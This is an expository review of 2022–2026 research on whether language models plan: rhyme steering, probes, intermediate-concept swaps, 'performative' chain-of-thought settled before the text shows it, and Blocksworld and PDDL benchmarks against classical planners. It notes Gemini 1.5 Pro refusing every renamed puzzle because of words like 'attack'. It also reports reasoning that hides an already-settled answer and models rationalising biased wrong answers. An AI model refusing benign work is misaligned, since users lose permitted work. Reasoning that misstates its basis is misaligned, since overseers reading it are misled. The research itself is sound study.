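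Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method, called steering, on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted this from the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token of a new prompt. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

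To check that the earlier words led up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the last word again. Although the remaining text gave no cue to rhyme, every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They concluded that hidden planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. In their simplest test, models continued the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only if the next word will be "accountant". Among Alibaba's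 Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it should, and the smallest always wrote "a". When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the planned noun, the models became less likely to write "an".

Couplets were harder. Steering the larger Qwen models toward a new rhyme changed the ending to a perfect rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The rhyme seems to have little influence on most of the line as Qwen writes it. Features that mark the approaching end of the line then cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound.

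Part of this disagreement may come from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so only the words of the second could favour the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which favoured the rhyme regardless of the other words in the second line, so those words could have little further effect.

The strength of the evidence for planning also depends on where researchers intervene. Steering at the last word of the first line is much like editing the prompt, because it changes the sound the next line has to rhyme with. If the whole second line then changes, the required sound has influenced it, but the network may not have chosen an ending in advance. The evidence from Haiku is stronger because the newline has no sound, and the features there represented particular words. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering at the newline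 had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

### Information the network has but doesn't use

A common way to look for a hidden plan is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyme word of the second line from the activations at the newline. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, this worked much better than predicting it from the tokens that followed.

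Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and copied activations from the second run into the first. If the model relied on those activations, its next line should rhyme with "fear". The table gives the share of lines, across five such pairs, that switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | Activations copied at the last word | Activations copied at the newline |
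|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme stored at the newline. Five of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, were mostly responsible for bringing it there. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word itself, even though a probe could detect the rhyme at the newline. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

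When a probe predicts a later word from a model's activations, it shows only that the activations contain enough information to make the prediction. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but writing the sequence takes no planning. Interventions are better evidence because researchers change the information and check whether the output changes. But Ma and Rui point out that a network might respond to a rhyme inserted at the newline even if it doesn't normally use the one already there.

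### Swapping the middle step of a chain

Interventions can also show whether a model works through the steps of a chained question when it writes only the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports such tests on newer Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. They could then look in the activations for words the model had not written, and swap one for another.

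One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer to match in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

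The swap might have worked only because the direction for "spider" also partly encodes "8". But swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, as expected if the network first finds the animal and then its number of legs. With (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order in successive layers of Opus 4.5. Suppressing the strongest of these word directions over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero. It harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, probably because the text held the intermediate results.

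The same method gave a new example of a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line that ended in "the coming fight". The researchers could read "fight" in the network at the start of that line. When they swapped it for "light", the word before the rhyme changed too, and the line ended in "morning light".

Whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" could be read from its activations. Replacing it there with "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

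### How far ahead a chain of thought is fixed

The second line of a couplet is only a few words long, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens to find out how much of this text, and of the answer, is already represented at each point. It takes the activations h at one token in one layer and computes

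h′ = GeLU((h + e)A)B, P = softmax(h′L).

The trained matrix A compresses the activations to 256 numbers, and B expands them again. GeLU is a standard function that lets the probe learn nonlinear relationships. The vector e specifies which of the next eight tokens to predict, and L is the model's own output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Other versions of the probe predict the final answer or the total length of the reasoning.

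Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks, from general-knowledge questions to competition mathematics and logic puzzles. They had trained the smaller model on these tasks by reinforcement learning. It reasoned more briefly and directly, so they treated its results as an upper bound on hidden planning.

In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. In the trained model, the probe's score for the right answer was 0.51, no better than guessing, when one digit was left to count, and it rose to 0.97 after the last digit. In another task, the model has to say whether two points in a network of links are connected, and the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

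The probe could not predict the wording far ahead either. Its top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally declined after that. It predicted more distant tokens better on Parity and the path task, where the text follows a regular pattern. Its predictions of the total length were unreliable on most tasks. Parity was an exception, but the probe could have used the length of the list of digits, since a longer list needs longer reasoning.

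On questions of general knowledge and common sense, the probe often detected some sign of the answer near the start. But this early answer was less accurate than the one the model gave when asked to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues regard the early answer as a rough impression, and conclude that models have a "myopic horizon" with no precise global plan.

The Parity result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. A model that can't do the whole count inside the network can't have the answer before the last digit, and both models were close to guessing when they had to answer Parity questions directly. They could still have had a plan for the procedure, such as "go through the digits, keep count, then check whether the total is odd". The tests of wording and length come closer to detecting such an outline, but a model could have an outline without having settled the wording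 or length.

Tele-Lens could also miss information that is spread over several tokens. In a study of other models, described below, probes that used one token at a time identified the final answer to four-option questions at most 32% of the time, while probes that combined many tokens reached 88%.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of predicting a model's final answer from its unfinished reasoning, using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. A probe predicted the answer from the model's activations so far. In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option at once. A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the text indicated, or none if it didn't yet indicate one.

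On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers agreed with the final answer far more often than chance from the start, while the monitor reached the same level only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that is already settled. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the written steps contributed to the answer.

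They measured the difference by comparing how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the text went on. A gap of zero means each stretch of text helped both equally. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat even on the hard questions. Difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller models trained to imitate R1, the answers to MMLU-Redux questions became readable later, probably because these models could recall fewer of them immediately.

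One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe's confidence was over 90% before R1 wrote anything, but R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Another question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

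Models backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045), so these moments seem to reflect real uncertainty about the answer. But they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so a "wait" in the text is a poor indicator of when the network's internal answer changed.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the company where most of the researchers work, stresses that "performative" does not mean deceptive. Training gives the model little reason to reveal an answer early. Much of the extra text is unnecessary. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, this cut tokens by 68% on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut tokens by 33% with no loss of accuracy.

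An answer settled this early resembles "rabbit" in the couplet, since the ending is fixed before the words that lead up to it. But Boppana and colleagues only tracked the answer and did not replace it inside the network to see whether the reasoning would change to fit. Maar and colleagues point to behavioural evidence that it might. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models biased toward a wrong answer often wrote out reasoning that justified it.

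## Blocksworld: from failure to parity with planning programs

A model can settle on a rhyme or a multiple-choice option early without having to search for it. Researchers test whether a model can produce a long plan that works by giving it puzzles in which an ordinary program can check every step. The puzzle they use most is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. In 2022, language models failed at it almost completely. By 2026, the best models could solve about as many problems as the strongest planning programs in Blocksworld and seven other puzzles.

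### A four-block problem

Block b3 stands on b1, and b1 stands on b4. Blocks b4 and b2 stand on the table. The goal is to have b2 on b4 and b3 on b1. The hand can hold only one block, and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL problem consists of a domain file, which defines the actions and the kinds of facts that can hold, and a task file, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Here the starting facts include `(on b3 b1)`, `(clear b3)` and `(handempty)`, where "clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. Blocksworld has four actions.

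| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| put-down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| unstack x y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear |
| stack x y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |

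The following plan solves the problem in eight actions. The last column lists each tower from bottom to top.

| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b3 b1 | b3 on b1, b3 clear, hand empty | b4-b1, b2; hand holds b3 |
| 2 | put-down b3 | hand holds b3 | b4-b1, b2, b3 |
| 3 | unstack b1 b4 | b1 on b4, b1 clear, hand empty | b4, b2, b3; hand holds b1 |
| 4 | put-down b1 | hand holds b1 | b4, b2, b3, b1 |
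| 5 | pick-up b2 | b2 on table, b2 clear, hand empty | b4, b3, b1; hand holds b2 |
| 6 | stack b2 b4 | hand holds b2, b4 clear | b4-b2, b3, b1 |
| 7 | pick-up b3 | b3 on table, b3 clear, hand empty | b4-b2, b1; hand holds b3 |
| 8 | stack b3 b1 | hand holds b3, b1 clear | b4-b2, b1-b3 |

A validator is a program that goes through a plan in this way. The usual one is VAL. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that VAL simulates the plan, checks the preconditions of every action, and then checks whether the goal is met. If the plan left out the first two actions, VAL would reject it at "unstack b1 b4", because b3 would still be on b1. VAL accepts any plan that works, regardless of its length or how the planner arrived at it.

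Any plan for this problem needs at least eight actions. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down. Blocks b1 and b2 must each move once, and b3 must move twice, off b1 and back again. One of the two goals, b3 on b1, is already true at the start, and every solution must temporarily undo it. A greedy system that never reduced the number of satisfied goals could not take the first step.

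### PlanBench and the case for retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began testing language models on Blocksworld in the days of GPT-3. Other researchers had been using household tasks, such as fetching things in a kitchen, without specifying exactly which actions were possible, so people tended to accept plans that sounded sensible but could not be carried out. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) put the rules in the prompt and used a program to check the plans. Only about 3% of the plans from two versions of GPT-3 and BLOOM worked. Human volunteers did much better. A classical planner called LPG could repair the failed plans fairly easily, so they were still of some use as drafts.

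The group's benchmark, which Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *PlanBench*, contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of them, and GPT-4, which they added later, solved 34.3%. PlanBench also tests related skills, such as predicting the state that results from a given sequence of actions. GPT-4 got this right in only 31.8% of cases. If it had been finding plans by simulating actions, one would expect it to be better at simulating them than at planning. (*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) later tested eight such skills separately.)

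VAL counted one of GPT-4's plans as a success even though it was longer than necessary. The red block stood on the blue one, the yellow block stood on the orange one, and the goal was to have orange on red. The shortest plan moves yellow to the table and then orange onto red, which takes four actions. GPT-4's plan took six because it also moved red to the table, although red was already clear.

Kambhampati concluded that the models were retrieving plans rather than making them. In a 2023 essay for Communications of the ACM, he saw nothing in how they are trained or used to suggest that they could do "any type of principled reasoning". His group calls the process approximate retrieval. On this account, a model's training text contains many plans, and the model can adapt one of them to a new request and produce a plan that looks right without checking whether each action is possible. This would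 explain why so many plans failed and why LPG could still repair them.

A model that solves ordinary Blocksworld problems may not be planning. Textbooks and papers have used the puzzle for decades, so the model could have learned what solutions look like.

### The same puzzle under other names

PlanBench therefore includes versions in which only the names differ. In Mystery Blocksworld, the four actions are called attack, succumb, feast and overcome. An empty hand is "harmony", a block in the hand is in "pain", and when b2 is on b4, b2 "craves" b4. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. Every version is the same problem for a classical planner, because it ignores what the names mean. A model that depends on remembered text about blocks should do much worse on the renamed versions.

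Until late 2024, models did much worse on Blocksworld problems when the usual terms were replaced with strange words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten models. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no model solved 5% of the disguised ones. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the strange words back into blocks raised its score on the disguised problems only to 10%. Models are good at translating, so one that could also reason about blocks should have gained far more from this help.

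Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter rated the Mystery problems as possibly dangerous, presumably because the disguise uses words like "attack" and "pain", so the model refused to answer any of them.

### The first reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week.

| Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
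| Plain names, 3–5 blocks | 97.8% |
| Mystery names, 3–5 blocks | 52.8% |
| Random strings, 3–5 blocks | 37.3% |
| Plain names, 6–20 blocks, at least 20 steps | 23.6% |

The results in the second and third rows were the first real progress on the disguised problems. Kambhampati's group now described o1 as an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to the approximate retrievers that came before it. The last row covers 110 larger problems. Most of those that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

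o1-preview's mistakes were often failures to track the blocks. In one printed example, six blocks stand in a single tower, and the model's fourth action stacks b on c while e is still on c. The rest of the plan continues as if this had worked. VAL stops at that action, but a search that tracked the state correctly would never have generated it.

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. They made these by adding a contradictory goal to ordinary problems, such as c on d when the goal already had d on c. Spotting the contradiction takes one inference and no search. The model identified 27% of the problems as unsolvable, and for 54% it wrote a full plan that could not work. In one case it argued that a was "on" c because a was on b and b was on c.

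Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 small problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. On the plain ones, o1-preview took 40 seconds on average and cost about $42 per hundred problems.

### Pairing a model with a verifier

In Kambhampati's own proposal, LLM-Modulo, a model suggests plans and an outside program checks them. If a plan fails, the program's report of the fault goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass, so it may give no answer, but any plan it gives is correct if the formal description of the problem is correct. Kambhampati's slides for a 2024 tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML list other uses for the model, including guessing the rules of a domain and translating between formats.

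Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tried this with o1-preview in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. On the 110 larger Blocksworld problems, its success rate rose from 24% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and the cost rose from $52 to $139. Retrying alone would have produced some of that gain. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 24% chance of success, seven attempts would solve about 85% of the problems. But the longer problems were much harder, so retrying alone would probably have solved fewer, and the verifier's reports seem to have helped.

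A verifier cannot make up for a model that rarely generates good plans. Adding one raised the smaller o1-mini's score from 0.9% to only 10% on the same problems. On easier tasks, a cheap model with a verifier can beat a reasoning model without one. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o mini reached 97% after up to 50 rounds with a verifier for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

In these experiments the model proposes plans and the verifier filters them, so when the combination succeeds, part of the comparison between alternatives has happened in the loop rather than in the model. Testing whether the model can compare alternatives by itself requires removing the verifier's feedback and using problems hard enough to challenge a dedicated planning program.

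### Against the competition winners

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) reported average success rates of only 63.4% across several PDDL domains for the two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Results improved within months.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where researchers compare their planners. It has 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, generated so that no model could have seen the answers. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's. Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than a thousand actions.

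Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a program to search for a plan or run VAL on a draft. The comparison planners were LAMA, which earlier studies of language models had used as a baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. VAL checked the models' plans.

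Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in a later version, solved 245 tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205. Among the planning programs, Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 only 20, so nearly all of the progress came with the reasoning models.

The table shows how the tasks divide by domain. "Disguised" means that random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

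| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint a pattern with robots) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (explore a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
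| Sokoban (push boxes to their places) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small for a test with one attempt per task. It solved four more Transport problems when the names were disguised, which gives some idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The three planners also have different strengths, and choosing the best one for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. "Parity" is therefore a fair description of the result, which is remarkable for a general-purpose model not built for planning.

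### What the disguise still costs

Random names reduced GPT-5's total by about a quarter, DeepSeek-R1's by 41% (from 157 to 93), and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by less than 6%. Meaningful names therefore still help, but Gemini can manage largely without them. It wrote much more reasoning on the tasks with random names, however, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Changing the names does not always hide the domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it often recognised the domain from its structure. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid with things to push around, even though every name was a random string. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never recognised the others, so it could have been using remembered strategies in half of the disguised test.

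However, recognition does not seem to explain the high score. If it did, the disguise should have done more harm in the four domains that Gemini failed to recognise, but the net loss was seven tasks both in those four and in the four it did recognise.

Results on disguised problems vary more in other tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on Mystery Blocksworld. Without help, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of the problems and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the problems into PDDL for a classical planner to solve, the combination reached 100%. The low unaided score is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on much larger disguised problems. One possible reason is that another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each plan corresponded to a reference answer, and a correct plan can differ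 from the reference.

Random strings may be a mild form of disguise because they mean nothing, and misleading names can do more harm. Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, used a language model to search for names that would make reasoning models fail. The best attacks cut planning performance by more than 70%, even in systems designed to be robust. The models still showed some understanding of the disguised domain, but their reasoning got much worse when they had to plan in it. The change of names would not have affected a classical planner. This is the strongest recent evidence for the sceptics' view that models' planning depends on associations between words. It doesn't show that models can only retrieve, because a model without any ability to plan could not have solved 231 large problems written in random strings.

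Two other complaints still apply despite the higher scores: models don't guarantee valid plans, and they use far more computing resources than planning programs. Corrêa and colleagues could rely on the models' plans only because VAL had rejected the invalid ones. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory just to run. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at several orders of magnitude.

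Kambhampati's interest has meanwhile moved to the value of models' written reasoning. Gary Marcus, another longtime critic, reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Kambhampati has argued for years that these reasoning traces are less than they appear to be. Kambhampati (2026) discussed them again, along with verifiers, in a July talk titled *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*.

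### A valid plan may need no search

Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires the shortest plan or the one whose actions have the lowest total weight. Corrêa and colleagues tested satisficing planning. In Blocksworld, this distinction greatly affects what a good score means.

A simple method produces a valid plan for every solvable Blocksworld problem without looking ahead or comparing alternatives. It first puts every block on the table, starting from the top of each tower, and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. With n blocks, at most n − 1 have to come down and at most n − 1 have to go up. Each move takes two actions, so the plan never has more than 4(n − 1) actions, or 1,904 for 477 blocks.

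For the four-block problem above, the recipe gives the same eight-action plan, which happens to be the shortest. On other problems, it can be very wasteful. If the goal were to leave the tower of b4, b1 and b3 as it is and put b2 on top, two actions would be enough, but the recipe would take the tower apart and rebuild it, using ten in total.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this recipe, according to the reasoning that Corrêa and colleagues read. GPT-4's unnecessary removal of the red block in 2023 fits it as well. A short program written specially for Blocksworld could use the recipe to solve all 45 tasks. LAMA solved only 28 because it is a general planner and has to search for each plan. Gemini came to the task already knowing a method. Where it used the recipe and still failed, finding a plan was not the difficulty. It must have made a mistake in carrying out the method, or run out of room.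 (The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how such mistakes build up.)

Knowing a method also seems to explain the models' best domains. In Spanner, the path to the gate runs one way and each spanner works only once, so the agent has to collect enough spanners as it walks. Once a solver sees this, it only has to repeat the same steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks, while LAMA solved only 15. LAMA guides its search with estimates that ignore what actions use up, so one spanner is counted as enough for two nuts. Childsnack is similarly repetitive. For each child, the solver has to make a sandwich that suits the child's allergies and take it to the right table. Gemini solved 44 tasks there, and the best planner solved 31.

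If models did well wherever a rule was enough and badly wherever a problem needed search, Sokoban should be their weakest domain. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so the solver has to consider the consequences of a push before making it. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. In 2024, o1-preview solved 12.7% of a set of small Sokoban puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of the competition tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved nearly half. No simple recipe covers Sokoban, so the models' successes there are better evidence of search than valid Blocksworld plans are.

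But Gemini fell further behind in two other domains. In Miconic, where an elevator takes passengers to their floors, all three planners solved all 45 tasks and Gemini missed nine. In Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles collect samples, take pictures and send back data, Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Both domains have very long plans, with LAMA's longest reaching 1,438 actions in Miconic and 1,194 in Rovers. An elevator can always deliver everyone by fetching passengers one at a time, so Gemini's failures in Miconic can hardly come from an inability to search. It more likely loses track of the state over hundreds of actions. Models can sometimes handle plans this long, though, since GPT-5 found one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions.

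### Shortest plans

The recipe doesn't help when the plan must be as short as possible. Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, as Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in 1992, and every known method is slow on some large problems. The difficulty is choosing which block to move first when several are in one another's way, since the right choice saves moves later. A model that reliably found shortest plans in such cases would have to compare alternatives, or do something equivalent.

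Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems where classical planners did not. In one series, the model had to collect blocks from the middle of many towers and build them into a new tower. The planner LAMA failed or gave increasingly wasteful plans beyond about 25 goal blocks. A*, a search method that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems. Gemini produced some shortest plans with more than 100 goal blocks. It also succeeded when the researchers rewrote the puzzle as a task about attaching and detaching nodes in a graph, although it began to fail on smaller problems.

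The comparison was hard on the planners, which had 60 seconds per problem instead of the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed. More importantly, Bohnet and colleagues had arranged the problems so that no two goal blocks started in the same tower. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(k − 1).

Here k is the number of goal blocks, depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and the sum is over all k goal blocks. In one problem, b3 has seven blocks on top of it, b16 has three, and the goal is to have b3 on b16. Clearing both takes 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 actions, and moving b3 takes two more, for a total of 22. The order in which the solver clears the towers makes no difference. These problems therefore lack the choice that makes shortest plans hard to find, and a slightly more efficient recipe solves them all by removing only the blocks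 that are in the way.

Gemini's reasoning appears to follow that recipe. Summaries of it list the blocks above each goal block, then the actions for removing them. On the problems it solved, the model wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning per action in the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. A solver that tried many alternatives and abandoned most of them would probably need more reasoning per action as the problems grew. Bohnet and colleagues likewise conclude that the model works through the towers one after another. This is still impressive multi-step reasoning, since the prompt lists the facts in scrambled order and the model has to piece each tower together from them.

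In a harder version, Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, so that work on one could affect the other. Gemini found valid plans about as often as before, for roughly 58% of the problems. But it found a shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21% in the original series, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. (Even 21% is lower than the paper's description of "near-perfect precision" would suggest.) When the efficient method no longer applied, the model used a less efficient one that still reached the goal.

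## Two abilities behind one planning score

In the harder Blocksworld series, Gemini 3 Pro often reached the goal but seldom by the shortest route. A score for complete plans doesn't show which part of planning went wrong. Researchers can learn more by separately testing the smaller judgements a planner makes while forming a plan.

*ACPBench* (2024) did this with seven kinds of question, in yes-or-no or multiple-choice form. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) required models to write their own answers and added an eighth kind of question. It has ten questions of each kind in each of 13 planning domains, or 1,040 in all.

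### Eight questions about a ferry

One of the domains involves a ferry that carries one car at a time. Suppose the ferry is at the west port with the red car on board. The blue car is in the west and the green car is in the east. The goal is to have the red and blue cars in the east and the green car in the west.

| Question type | What the model must name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action allowed now | Unload red; sail east |
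| Progression | What an action changes | After unloading red, the ferry is empty and red is in the west; red is no longer on board |
| Validation | The first impossible action in a plan | In "unload red, load blue, load red", the third, because the ferry is full |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal closer | Sail east |
| Justification | A shorter plan, with one or two needless actions removed | Drop "sail east, sail west" if nothing happens in between |
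| Reachability | A fact that can never become true | None here; in a domain with aircraft, a plane standing at a place without an airport |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible | Sail from the west port to the west port |
| Landmark | A fact that must be true at some point in every solution | Blue is on board |

A solver only has to check each action against the current situation to answer the applicability question. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every solution. Kokel and colleagues check a proposed landmark by having a planning program look for a solution in which that fact never becomes true. If the program proves that none exists, the landmark is genuine. Reachability can be as hard as planning, because showing that a fact is unreachable requires ruling out every sequence of actions that might make it true.

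### One ability or two

Models do much better on some of these questions than on others. The simplest explanation is that some are harder, but Sukai Huang and colleagues at Monash University proposed in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that the questions draw on two different abilities.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

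p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. With two abilities, one option is to add them together, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. Huang and colleagues also tried a non-compensatory formula, which multiplies two probabilities:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

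Take a model with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −1, and a question with both difficulties at zero. The two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.27, and the chance of a right answer is their product, 0.24. Raising θ₁ from 2 to 4 increases that chance only to 0.98 × 0.27 = 0.26, while raising θ₂ from −1 to 1 increases it to 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64. Under the additive formula, the same model would start at 0.73, and raising θ₁ alone to 4 would bring it to 0.95.

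The data came from 11 openly released models in Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, with a chain of thought, or with a scratchpad. The scratchpad was a set of files in which the model was to record the states it still had to explore, those it had visited, dead ends and candidate answers. Each model under each condition counted as a separate test-taker.

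Huang and colleagues hid some of the results and tested how well each formula predicted them. The average error (a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 0.357 with one ability, 0.353 with two that add, and 0.325 with two that multiply. Using four abilities reduced it only to 0.319. Most of the gain therefore came with the second ability, and only when weakness in it could hold a model back. The share of hidden results that the formula predicted correctly rose modestly, from 84.7% to 86.1%.

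They also relied on AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured two multiplied abilities, but the BIC result is fragile. BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, and the published figures correspond to a sample of nine. The comparison tested an earlier set of nine models under three conditions, which makes 27 test-takers. With 27 in the formula, BIC would favour a single ability, so the predictions of hidden results are better evidence.

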